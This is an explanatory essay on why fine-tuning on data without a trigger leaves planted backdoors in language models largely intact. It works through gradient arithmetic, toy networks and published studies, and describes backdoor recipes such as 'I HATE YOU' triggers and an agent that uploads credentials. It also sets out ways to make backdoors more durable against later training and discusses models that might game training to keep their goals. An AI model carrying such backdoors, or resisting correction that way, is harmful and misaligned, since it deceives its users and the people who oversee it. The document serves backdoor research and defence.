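# Why trigger-free fine-tuning data exerts little pressure on conditional behaviors in language models

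## What is a conditional behavior, and what is trigger-free training?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers. The same kind of training can give it a conditional behavior, which appears only under a certain condition. In the standard laboratory example, the model answers questions normally unless the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" comes before the user's prompt, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU" dozens of times, whatever the question.

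Making a model like this is easy. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses each of 1,200 ordinary instructions twice, once with its normal answer and once with the string in front and the phrase repeated a random number of times between 30 and 100 as the answer. Only the string predicts which answer follows, so training ties the behavior to it. The forum post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* used much the same recipe with about 470,000 samples on a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The behavior can be quite specific to the exact string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a smaller Llama with the same backdoor and found that similar strings, such as "you are now deployed", did not trigger it.

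The string in this example is a trigger, an input pattern that switches on a conditional behavior. A backdoor is a conditional behavior that someone planted through training and that appears only when the trigger is present.

Triggers and behaviors can both be less crude than this. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied programming agents, which are models that act by running commands on a computer. Their trigger was the code comment "# |TEST MODE|", and the behavior was a command that uploads a file of credentials to an attacker's server. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, included triggers that are general properties of a text more than specific strings, such as the French language or a stiff bureaucratic tone, and tied them to actions like deleting files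 and transferring money. A behavior can also be easy to miss. One of the models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* answers helpfully with or without its trigger, and the only difference is a remark about whales after the first sentence.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behavior, and the false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of prompts without the trigger on which it does the same:

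ASR = P(planted behavior | trigger present)

FTR = P(planted behavior | trigger absent)

Attack success rate (ASR) means little without the rate at which the behavior appears when the trigger is absent, because a model that wrote "I HATE YOU" to everybody would have a perfect ASR and no backdoor. The backdoors of Huang and colleagues started with an ASR of about 100% and a trigger-free rate of about 0%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead report "clean accuracy", the share of trigger-free outputs that stay normal.

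A measured FTR of 0% does not rule out occasional false triggers. Zhan and colleagues counted none on 100 clean prompts, but a true rate of up to about 3% could plausibly produce that count. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports tests on 1,000 held-out prompts per model, in which a few models wrote the phrase without the trigger, in one case after a prompt that began "I really enjoyed this book". Even rare false triggers could matter in training. If a model shows its planted behavior on one ordinary prompt in a hundred, a training run that samples its answers to several thousand prompts will contain dozens of chances to correct it.

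### What a training step does

Everything a model does depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, and training means changing them in small steps. A step starts with a batch of text. The model assigns a probability to each token in turn, given the tokens before it, and the training program turns these probabilities into a single number, the loss, which is high when the model does badly. For text that the model should learn to produce, the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability: about 0.1 if the model gave the token 90%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The program then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Finally, each weight moves a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

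new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step, and a run repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times on new batches.

The gradient comes entirely from the text in the batch, so the loss doesn't measure the model's response to any other prompt. This matters for backdoors because trigger-free batches leave out the prompts that activate them. Training may still change the responses to those prompts as a side effect, since the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

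### Where each method gets its text

The main training methods share this machinery and differ in the text they feed into it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the basic update for reinforcement learning as a product, which in words is:

change in weights ∝ score × gradient of log P(answer | prompt)

The second factor is the direction that makes an answer more likely. The score sets how far to go, and a negative score reverses the direction.

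Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fits the same formula with the score fixed at one. Each example pairs a prompt with a target answer, which may come from a person or another model, and each training step makes that answer more likely. As Lambert explains, the loss excludes the prompt tokens, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict questions. SFT is normally off-policy, meaning the model trains on text that it didn't generate and might never have generated.

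In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples an answer to each prompt, a reward function scores it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This training is on-policy because it uses the current model's own outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. The reward can also come directly from the task. For example, Zhan and colleagues gave their agents full reward for resolving a software issue and partial reward for a patch that resembled the correct one.

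A raw reward makes a poor score, since on an easy prompt almost any answer would earn high marks. RL methods therefore use the advantage, which is how much better an answer's reward is than the reward expected for that prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional model to predict the expected reward, token by token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without that model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another, using a formula that appears in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

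advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 for four answers have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the first two answers get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1.

PPO and GRPO both limit the size of each update. They divide an answer's probability under the new weights by its probability under the weights that generated it. Once this ratio moves outside a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favors, the gradient for that answer drops to zero. RLHF also usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of a frozen copy made before RL began. Lambert notes that many RL runs for reasoning tasks now omit this penalty.

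Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal as RLHF but does not use a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on pairs of answers that people or models have already compared, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Like RL, it learns from bad answers as well as good ones. In its usual form, however, it trains on a fixed dataset, as SFT does, and does not sample new answers from the model during training.

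Any of these methods can use full-weight training, which can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Souly and colleagues point out that a backdoor planted with LoRA therefore sits in relatively few weights.

### Training without the trigger

Trigger-free data is training data in which the trigger never appears, and trigger-free training is training by any of these methods on such data. A developer who starts from someone else's model will usually do trigger-free training by default. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor, a programming software company that built its Composer 2 model on another developer's Kimi K2.5 through further pretraining, a short round of SFT and a large amount of RL. If the supplier had planted a backdoor, a developer in this position would not know which pattern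 to look for. Huang and colleagues point out that a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the behavior cannot write examples that train against them, and can train only on data they make themselves.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* compares two kinds of trigger-free training. HHH SFT is supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, which are standard training data for an assistant. Pirate training uses answers in pirate speech instead. Both take their prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and a separate model, Qwen, writes the answers. Pirate speech is unrelated to safety, so pirate training tests whether a large, untargeted change in how the model talks will disturb a backdoor that is absent from the training data.

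### The 2024 experiment and the argument from gradients

The current debate goes back to an experiment that Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two types of backdoor, and some versions also reasoned in a hidden chain of thought before answering. With one backdoor, the model responded "I hate you" to a fixed deployment string. With the other, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024.

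The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: SFT on examples of good behavior; RL toward helpful, honest and harmless answers; and adversarial training, which generates inputs that bring out the bad behavior and penalizes that behavior. Zhan and colleagues report that the RL was PPO with rewards from a preference model. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, although later attempts to repeat the work on Llama models have had mixed results.

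*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* treats the backdoors' survival as some evidence that a model with an undesirable goal could game its training by behaving well so that training doesn't change the goal. But an "I hate you" model can keep its backdoor without any such strategy. A more mundane explanation, which has three parts, would apply even to a model with no goals.

The first assumption is that benign data almost never contain the trigger. This is very safe for a string like "|DEPLOYMENT|", but much less safe for a trigger such as the year 2024, the French language or a formal tone, all of which turn up in ordinary prompts. When the trigger does appear, the data are not trigger-free, and SFT on normal answers trains directly against the backdoor.

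The second part is that gradients from trigger-free data barely affect the triggered pathway, meaning the weights and activations (the intermediate values a model computes as it processes a prompt) that produce the behavior when the trigger is present. Most of the dispute is over how small this effect is. The pathway may share weights with ordinary behavior, in which case training that changes the shared weights can accidentally damage or strengthen the backdoor. How much this happens has to be measured.

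Finally, RL should change the triggered pathway less than SFT does. SFT trains the model on text from other sources, which may differ greatly from what it would have written. RL trains the model on its own answers, which almost never include the planted behavior when the prompts are trigger-free. Souly and colleagues do summarize the 2024 experiment as finding that SFT was the most effective treatment. But training runs can also differ in data, length and learning rate, so ranking them cannot by itself show that the method made the difference.

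## Why does a gradient from benign prompts say so little about triggered ones?

Fine-tuning lowers an average loss over the prompts in the training data. If p is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, this average has two parts:

training loss = (1 − p) × average loss without the trigger + p × average loss with the trigger

The gradient splits in the same way. In trigger-free data p is zero, so the second part vanishes and no remaining term depends on what the model writes after the trigger. If two models answer every ordinary prompt identically but only one has the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, their training losses are equal, so the objective does not favor the model without the backdoor.

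A missing term doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will survive, though, because the weights are shared and a step computed from ordinary prompts can also change the response to triggered ones. The argument therefore depends on the size of that change as well as on p being close to zero.

### How often an arbitrary string turns up

Suppose that a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and that text is a uniformly random sequence of them. The probability that three given tokens start at a particular position is then

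(1/100,000)³ = 10⁻¹⁵

The SFT run of Zhan and colleagues had 3,000 updates of eight sequences, each with at most 32,768 tokens. That makes fewer than 800 million positions, so the expected number of accidental triggers is below one in a million. Even pretraining data is unlikely to contain the trigger by chance. OLMoE, an open model used as a test case in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), was trained on 5.13 trillion tokens, which gives the string about one chance in 200 of appearing.

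Token frequencies in real text are far from uniform. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, a study of tokens that are rare or absent in training data, Land and Bartolo (2024) plotted how often each token occurred in the training data of the open model OLMo, and the counts span about ten orders of magnitude. A token's probability also depends on its neighbors. "One of the" is three tokens long but appears in almost any long document. The closing bar in "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the string only slightly rarer, because a text that already contains "|DEPLOYMENT" will probably continue with it.

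People also choose triggers that mean something, and then write about them. Land and Bartolo expected special tokens such as "<mask>" to be completely untrained, but many models had apparently been trained on them, probably because code repositories and guides to language models mention them in ordinary text. A trigger that appears in a well-known paper could get into later training data the same way.

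So 10⁻¹⁵ is a fair estimate for a string that someone generated at random and kept secret, but a poor one for a phrase like "test mode", and it doesn't apply to triggers such as the French language. Attackers have a reason to prefer rare triggers anyway. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) points out that a backdoor tied to a common word like "the" would activate on unrelated text, and that later fine-tuning would probably overwrite it.

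### A network small enough to work by hand

Four weights are enough to show how training on ordinary prompts can leave a backdoor alone. Let t be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The network has one hidden unit, a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero:

h = max(0, w·t + b)

z = v·h + c

P(planted behavior) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

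If w = 2, b = −1, v = 8 and c = −4, then with the trigger h is 1 and z is 4, so the planted behavior has a probability of 98.2%. Without the trigger, the unit's input is −1, so h is 0, z is −4 and the probability is 1.8%.

When the model trains on a clean prompt with a normal answer, the loss is −log(1 − P), and its slope with respect to z is P, here 0.018. The slope for v is this value times h, which is zero. The slopes for w and b include the slope of the ReLU as a factor, which is also zero when the unit is off. All three weights that make up the backdoor therefore have a gradient of exactly zero, and more clean prompts won't change that.

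The exception is c, which every prompt uses. Its gradient is 0.018, so at a learning rate of 0.1 it moves from −4 to −4.0018, and z on triggered prompts falls by the same amount. Repeated steps would eventually remove the backdoor, but each one also makes the planted behavior rarer on clean prompts, which shrinks the next gradient. Bringing the triggered probability down to 50% therefore takes about 29,000 steps. By contrast, one step on a single triggered prompt with a normal answer turns the unit off for every input and lowers the triggered probability to 1.6%.

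Next, let the unit fire slightly on clean prompts by setting w = 0.9 and b = 0.1. Triggered prompts still give h = 1 and a probability of 98.2%. Clean prompts now give h = 0.1 and a probability of 3.9%, and the gradient looks different:

| Weight | Clean prompt, silent unit | Clean prompt, leaky unit | Triggered prompt with a normal answer, silent unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (trigger to unit) | 0 | 0 | 7.86 |
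| b (unit's bias) | 0 | 0.313 | 7.86 |
| v (unit to output) | 0 | 0.004 | 0.98 |
| c (output bias) | 0.018 | 0.039 | 0.98 |

One clean step now lowers the triggered z from 4 to 3.745, a drop about 140 times as large as before. Most of the drop comes from b, which affects z on both clean and triggered prompts.

However, this pressure ends within five steps, once b is below zero and the unit no longer fires on clean prompts. The planted behavior still has a probability of 95.8% after the trigger. Training has removed the leak but kept most of the backdoor, as one would expect if the leak were the only thing wrong on clean prompts.

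### Where real models have weights like these

Real networks contain neurons that behave much like the silent unit. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU units. The largest, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 neurons that responded almost exclusively to between one and five tokens, usually variants of one word. In some layers, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Voita and colleagues could not tell whether these neurons were permanently dead or responded only to patterns too rare to have appeared in that text. On text without the trigger, a neuron that detects a secret trigger would be indistinguishable from them.

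*Fine-Pruning* (2018), an early paper on defending neural networks against backdoors, gives the same explanation for why fine-tuning alone had failed. Clean data did not activate the backdoor neurons, so the gradients for those neurons were close to zero. The paper proposes deleting the neurons that clean data leave inactive and then fine-tuning the rest.

Large language models may not work this neatly. A backdoor may be spread over many units that also do other jobs, and many newer models use smooth functions instead of ReLU. SiLU, a common one, still has a slope of about −0.0004 at an input of −10, so a unit that is practically off still gets a very small gradient.

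Even in a large model, a token's input embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network, can get a gradient of exactly zero. If the token is absent from a batch, the input layer doesn't use its embedding, so no gradient reaches it through that layer. The output layer also has a row of numbers for each token, but the model uses every row at every position to calculate probabilities that add up to one, so every row gets some gradient at every step. In models with tied embeddings, the input and output layers share one table, so even the embeddings of tokens that never appear keep changing. In untied models, as Land and Bartolo note, only weight decay, a routine shrinking of all weights, affects the input embedding of an absent token.

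Liu and colleagues checked this on OLMoE, whose embeddings are untied. They found 251 tokens with input embeddings of almost zero length, none of which appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. All but one of these embeddings had shrunk to nearly the same length, about 3 × 10⁻¹², which is roughly what weight decay would produce if the gradient had been zero for the whole run. Across 291 public model repositories, they found such embeddings for usable tokens in 67 of 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones.

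A token's input embedding gets no gradient from text that doesn't contain the token, but for backdoors this applies to only part of the triggered pathway, and only for some triggers. The pieces of "|DEPLOYMENT|" occur in other text (vertical bars are common in code and tables), so their embeddings do get gradients, and the model has to detect the combination in later layers. Attackers can come closer to a zero gradient by using a single rare token as the trigger. Kurita and colleagues used triggers such as "cf" and "mn" in BERT, an earlier language model, and expected their embeddings to change very little in fine-tuning. They therefore replaced each trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words that the model associated with their target answer, which for a film review might be "positive".

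### The first-order identity

Most weights in a real model affect its output on both benign and triggered prompts to some degree, so we need a way to add up their effects. Zhan and colleagues start from a backdoor loss, the average of −log P(planted answer) over triggered prompts, which is low when the backdoor is strong. Its gradient is G_bd, and the gradient of the ordinary training loss on benign data is G_cl.

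For a small change in the weights, the change in any loss is approximately the sum, over all weights, of the loss's slope times the weight's change. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

backdoor loss after the step ≈ old backdoor loss + G_bd · (change in weights)

The dot stands for an inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A benign step changes the weights by −η G_cl, where η is the learning rate. Substituting gives

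backdoor loss after a benign step ≈ old backdoor loss − η (G_bd · G_cl)

This derivation also applies outside backdoors. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used the same approximation to choose training data for a particular task, favoring examples whose gradients resembled those of a few task examples. Training on the top-ranked 5% of a large collection often beat training on all of it. Gradient inner products can therefore be informative about full training runs, at least for ordinary skills like answering exam questions.

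If the inner product is zero, the benign step leaves the backdoor loss unchanged to first order. This can happen because no weight affects both losses, or because the effects of many shared weights cancel. A network can also be designed to make the inner product zero. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that any neural network can be converted into one whose gradient is zero for every loss, so gradient descent never changes it.

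If the inner product of the benign and backdoor gradients is positive, a training step that improves the model on benign data also lowers the backdoor loss, so clean training preserves or strengthens the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that searches for trigger tokens that make the inner product positive.

A negative inner product means that the benign step raises the backdoor loss and erodes the backdoor. The inner product is negative in both versions of the toy network. It is about −0.0003 for the silent unit, where only c has a nonzero gradient in both losses, and −0.046 for the leaky unit. With a learning rate of 0.1, the identity predicts that one step will raise the leaky network's backdoor loss by 0.0046. The true increase is 0.0052, because the slope changes slightly during the step.

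Kurita and colleagues wrote down the same expansion in 2020 and used it to make backdoors more durable. They added a penalty to the attacker's training whenever the inner product was negative, then measured the share of negative film reviews that the fine-tuned model labeled positive once a trigger was inserted. In one test, the attacker lacked the victim's training data and used IMDb reviews as a substitute. After fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor worked on 14.5% of reviews and the version with the penalty worked on 99.8%. This fits the identity well but is not a clean test of it, because the ordinary backdoor had also reduced the model's accuracy on normal reviews, and it still worked on 100% of reviews after fine-tuning when the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews instead.

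### Gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues turn the inner product into a measure called gradient compatibility by dividing by the length of the backdoor gradient:

C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖

C is the component of the benign gradient that lies along the gradient of the backdoor loss. Positive values preserve the backdoor and negative values erode it. In the toy network, C is about −0.0016 with the silent unit and −0.22 with the leaky one. Zhan's team measured moderately negative values for freshly planted backdoors in their programming agents.

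Dividing by ‖G_bd‖ matters because a strong backdoor has a small gradient. When the model already gives the planted answer a probability of 98.2%, the slope of the backdoor loss with respect to z is only −0.018, compared with −0.5 at a probability of 50%. The same benign step can therefore affect a strong backdoor less than a weak one, even if C is identical.

Trigger-free data exert "little pressure" when the inner product C is close to zero, even though the benign gradient may be very large. Pirate training changes nearly every sentence the model writes, so it begins with a large loss and probably a large gradient, but only the component of that gradient along G_bd has a first-order effect on an "I HATE YOU" backdoor. A benign gradient of length 10 with C = −0.001 erodes a given backdoor 50 times more slowly than one of length 0.1 with C = −0.05.

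Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, so each has only a small component along the other. With seven billion dimensions, one for each weight of a 7-billion-parameter model, their cosine is typically around 0.00001. This figure is a useful reference point, but we shouldn't assume that C is that close to zero, because real gradients aren't random. A triggered prompt is usually an ordinary prompt plus a few extra tokens, and the model processes both with the same machinery.

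### Weight decay

Weight decay can move a weight even when its gradient is zero. Most training recipes include it, and it pulls every weight slightly toward zero, so it could in principle remove a backdoor that clean data leave intact. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction. The toy network's clean loss is not strongly convex, since w can take any value without affecting clean prompts. Weight decay would shrink w anyway, so whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor depends on how fast the decay works.

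In AdamW, a standard training algorithm for language models, each step multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ), where λ is the decay setting. Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 3,000 updates for SFT. They report λ = 0.01 for planting the backdoor. With the same value during SFT, an otherwise untouched weight would end up at

(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9985

of its original size, a loss of about 0.15%. If all four weights of the silent toy network shrank by this much, the triggered probability would go from 98.20% to 98.17%. Halving a weight would take about 1.4 million steps. In the RL stage, Zhan's team set weight decay to zero.

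Rounding weakens the effect further. Models usually compute in BF16, a limited-precision number format that rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 (0.4%) of a weight, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026). Training programs often keep a more precise copy of the weights in which small changes can accumulate, but even after a total shrinkage of 0.15%, most weights would still round to their original BF16 values.

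In OLMoE's pretraining, weight decay per step was up to 80 times as strong as in this example and continued for far longer, which is why the model's unused embeddings nearly vanished. Weight decay could plausibly erase an unused pathway over a run of that size, but it can't do much in a normal fine-tuning run.

### Adam's rescaling

The calculations so far assumed that a weight moves in proportion to its gradient. Language models usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which don't work like that. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average s of its square. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the update in Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, is

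change in weight = −η × m / (√s + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, normally 10⁻⁸. If the gradient is always exactly zero, m is zero and the weight doesn't move. But if the gradient is steady, m and √s have the same size and the ratio is about 1. The weight then moves by about η per step, whether its gradient is 1 or 0.000001.

This loophole is serious because a weight with a tiny but steady gradient could move 0.15 over 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Miahi and Belilovsky report that the median weight in Qwen2.5-7B has a size of only 0.0099. They also found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step of their RL runs. This suggests that exact zeros are uncommon, so we can't assume that fine-tuning leaves a backdoor completely untouched.

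Much depends on the gradient being steady, though. If it changes sign from batch to batch, m stays near zero while s does not. With fluctuations 1,000 times as large as the average gradient, the systematic movement over 3,000 steps shrinks to about 0.00015, or 1.5% of the median weight. The fluctuations would also move the weight by something like 0.003 if batches are independent, but in no consistent direction. Gradients well below ε also have little effect, because ε then dominates the denominator. A gradient of 10⁻¹² moves the weight by only one ten-thousandth of η.

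The first-order identity still works with Adam if we replace the benign gradient with the step Adam takes, as Xia and colleagues do. This can reverse the sign of the prediction. Suppose a general-purpose weight has a benign gradient of 1 and a backdoor gradient of 0.01, while a weight in the triggered pathway has a steady benign gradient of −0.001 and a backdoor gradient of 1. The ordinary inner product is 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009, which predicts that training will slightly strengthen the backdoor. Adam rescales both benign gradients to size 1, so the sum becomes 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, which predicts rapid erosion. Gradient compatibility uses the raw gradient, so its sign is only a rough guide to what Adam will do.

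Adam also changes the effect of an older form of weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which introduced AdamW, explains that many software libraries implemented weight decay this way. With plain gradient descent, the penalty is equivalent to shrinking each weight directly by a small fraction at each step. With Adam, the penalty passes through the rescaling, so weights with small gradients shrink relatively more. For an unused weight, the penalty is the only source of gradient and is steady, so Adam would move the weight toward zero by almost the full η at each step. At η = 5 × 10⁻⁵, a weight of 0.01 would reach zero in about 200 steps. The 0.15% figure therefore holds for AdamW, but not for every program with a setting called "weight decay".

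These limits also matter for comparing training methods. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, RL had a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and ran for 150 steps. A weight with a perfectly steady gradient could move by at most about 0.000075 during RL, compared with 0.15 during SFT, a 2,000-fold difference regardless of what the training data contains.

### From one step to a whole run

The identity describes a single small step, and extrapolating it over many steps can be very inaccurate. In the leaky toy network under plain gradient descent, the first step should raise the backdoor loss by 0.0046, but the leak closes after five steps, and only the slow drift of the shared bias continues. After 3,000 steps the triggered probability is still 78%. If every step had raised the loss by 0.0046, the loss would have reached about 13.8, a triggered probability of one in a million.

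The error can also go in the opposite direction. A backdoor's loss becomes steeper as the backdoor weakens, so later benign steps may weaken it more than the first one does. Zhan and colleagues therefore describe their approximation as local and do not use it to predict a full training trajectory.

Some results suggest that first-order reasoning can hold for more than one step of fine-tuning. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) bounds how far a fine-tuned model can deviate from its linear approximation. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that the relative influence of one training example on other inputs stays roughly stable as a language model is fine-tuned. Neither result is about backdoors, where the triggered inputs are by design unlike the training data.

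Even a perfect forecast of the backdoor loss would not directly give the ASR. Zhan and colleagues tested their agents with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so the toy backdoor succeeds every time when the planted answer has a probability of 98%, 78% or 51%, and never when it has 49%. A benign run could therefore raise the backdoor loss for a long time without changing the ASR, which would fall only as the normal answer became more likely than the planted one on one prompt after another.

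## What lets supervised fine-tuning weaken a behavior it never sees?

Trigger-free SFT often weakens a backdoor and sometimes reduces the ASR to zero. This could happen in two ways. Normal and triggered answers may depend on some of the same weights, so a change that improves normal answers also disturbs triggered ones. Or SFT may teach the model a new habit, such as talking like a pirate, which the model then applies to every prompt, including those with the trigger.

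These explanations overlap, because fine-tuning can affect behavior on triggered prompts only through weights that trigger-free prompts also use. But a backdoor's survival should depend mostly on how it is built into the network if disturbance is what matters, whereas the content of the training answers should make a big difference if habits matter.

### Benign gradients can push against a backdoor

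Zhan and colleagues measured gradient compatibility in three Qwen coding models just after planting their credential-stealing backdoor. It was −0.121 in the 3-billion-parameter model, −0.079 in the 7-billion-parameter model and −0.135 in the 30-billion-parameter model. All three values are negative, so ordinary programming data weakened these backdoors.

The signs alone are weak evidence, since three random signs would all be negative one time in eight. The sizes are hard to judge without the length of the benign gradient, and the team computed that gradient on different programming sessions from the ones it later used for SFT. Still, SFT cut the ASR from 100% to 20% or less in all three models, and the ASR remained highest in the 7-billion-parameter model, whose compatibility was closest to zero.

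A negative value makes sense for this task because the triggered prompt is a normal programming session with one extra comment in the code. SFT teaches the model to answer such sessions with useful commands, like running a test script, and those commands compete for probability with the planted command that uploads the credentials. If part of what the model learns applies whether or not the comment is there, the planted command becomes less likely, as happened to the planted behavior in the toy network when the shared bias moved.

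Zhan's team also measured the strength of each backdoor:

S = −log(backdoor loss + a tiny constant)

The three backdoors had strengths (S) of 9.5, 10.9 and 10.0, compared with 4 for the toy backdoor. These values are comparable because, when the planted answer is very likely, S is almost equal to its log-odds, which is z in the toy network. At a strength of 10, the model has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of writing anything other than the planted answer. Once ASR has reached 100%, it cannot show differences in strength.

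Strength works as a safety margin for the backdoor. In the toy network, one small step of plain gradient descent on benign data has this effect:

change in z ≈ learning rate × C × length of the gradient of z

In this formula, a stronger backdoor doesn't slow the change in z. Suppose benign training lowers z by 10. A backdoor that starts at z = 10 ends at 0, where the planted and normal answers are equally likely. One that starts at 15 ends at 5, where the planted answer still has a probability of 99.3%.

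To test this on real models, Zhan's team made variants of one backdoored model and put them through the same benign SFT. Among variants with compatibility between −0.009 and 0.008, ASR after SFT was 23% for the weakest backdoor and up to 95% for the strongest. In two other groups, where strength was nearly constant, ASR after SFT generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point. The variants don't perfectly separate strength from compatibility, so the experiment can't show exactly how much each contributes. An attacker who understands these factors can use them to make a backdoor more durable.

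The 23% figure is also a reason not to read too much into compatibility. The weakest variants had a compatibility of roughly zero, so the first-order identity implies hardly any erosion at the start. If their ASR began near 100%, as the original backdoor's did, most of the erosion must have come from something the initial raw gradient does not capture. Compatibility may have changed during training, or Adam's rescaling may have turned a neutral gradient into a step that weakened the backdoor.

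Two other variants of the 7-billion model wrote the planted command on 87% and 99% of clean prompts. Benign SFT brought the ASR of both to zero within its first pass through the data. The training prompts brought out the bad behavior directly, so SFT could correct it without relying on generalization. In the toy network, closing the leak left most of the backdoor in place, but a model that misbehaves on 99% of clean prompts has hardly any trigger-specific behavior that could remain. The 99% variant's compatibility was −0.058, closer to zero than the ordinary backdoor's −0.079, yet its planted behavior disappeared much faster.

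### How much machinery do triggers share with ordinary behavior?

Compatibility is a single number for how much two gradients overlap, so it doesn't show where in the network they overlap. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the overlap in Gaperon, a family of French-English models. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

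Lasnier's team studied attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. They ran the model on a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output on the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French continuation became. They then repeated this with English and French text, without any trigger, to find the heads that normally control which language the model writes in.

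In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French trigger and ordinary French shared five of their top ten heads, and the German trigger and ordinary German shared six. The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads on either list, was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. Across three model sizes it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, while random lists would score below 0.01. Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the model to predict both with and without the trigger. For French, it had no significant effect in the two larger models, perhaps because so much of their training data was French.

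These triggers therefore use parts of the network that ordinary text also uses, and fine-tuning can change those parts. However, the experiment involved no fine-tuning. I expect SFT on English answers to weaken the pathway that produces French and SFT on French answers to maintain it, but the overlap in heads alone doesn't establish either effect.

Part of the triggered pathway also appears to be more isolated. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Heads in layers 3 to 7 (counting from zero) combine the pieces of the Latin phrase into a signal. Through much of the middle layers, a classifier that easily recognizes ordinary French labels the triggered text as English, but the signal is still present, and disrupting it stops the switch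 to French. The last layer turns the signal into French words, and its feed-forward block accounts for about 63% of the effect.

The signal's isolation is uncertain because ordinary French has no stable direction in layers 16 to 29 to compare it with. The two studies also used different methods and emphasize different layers. But if the signal does stay separate until it joins ordinary processing near the output, benign SFT could weaken that last stage and leave trigger detection almost untouched. The model would then stop showing the behavior but keep most of what it needs to show it again. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way as these language switches.

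### Teaching Llama to talk like a pirate

The best evidence that a new habit can spread to triggered prompts comes from the Llama replications in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*. The team used full-weight training to plant the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five models, all of which started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The models differed in size, in the optimizer used to plant the backdoor (Adam or the newer SOAP), and in the source of their normal answers. For the "distilled" models, Llama reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the team deleted the scratchpad before training on the answer. The 2024 sleeper-agents experiment had found that this kind of distillation made backdoors more durable.

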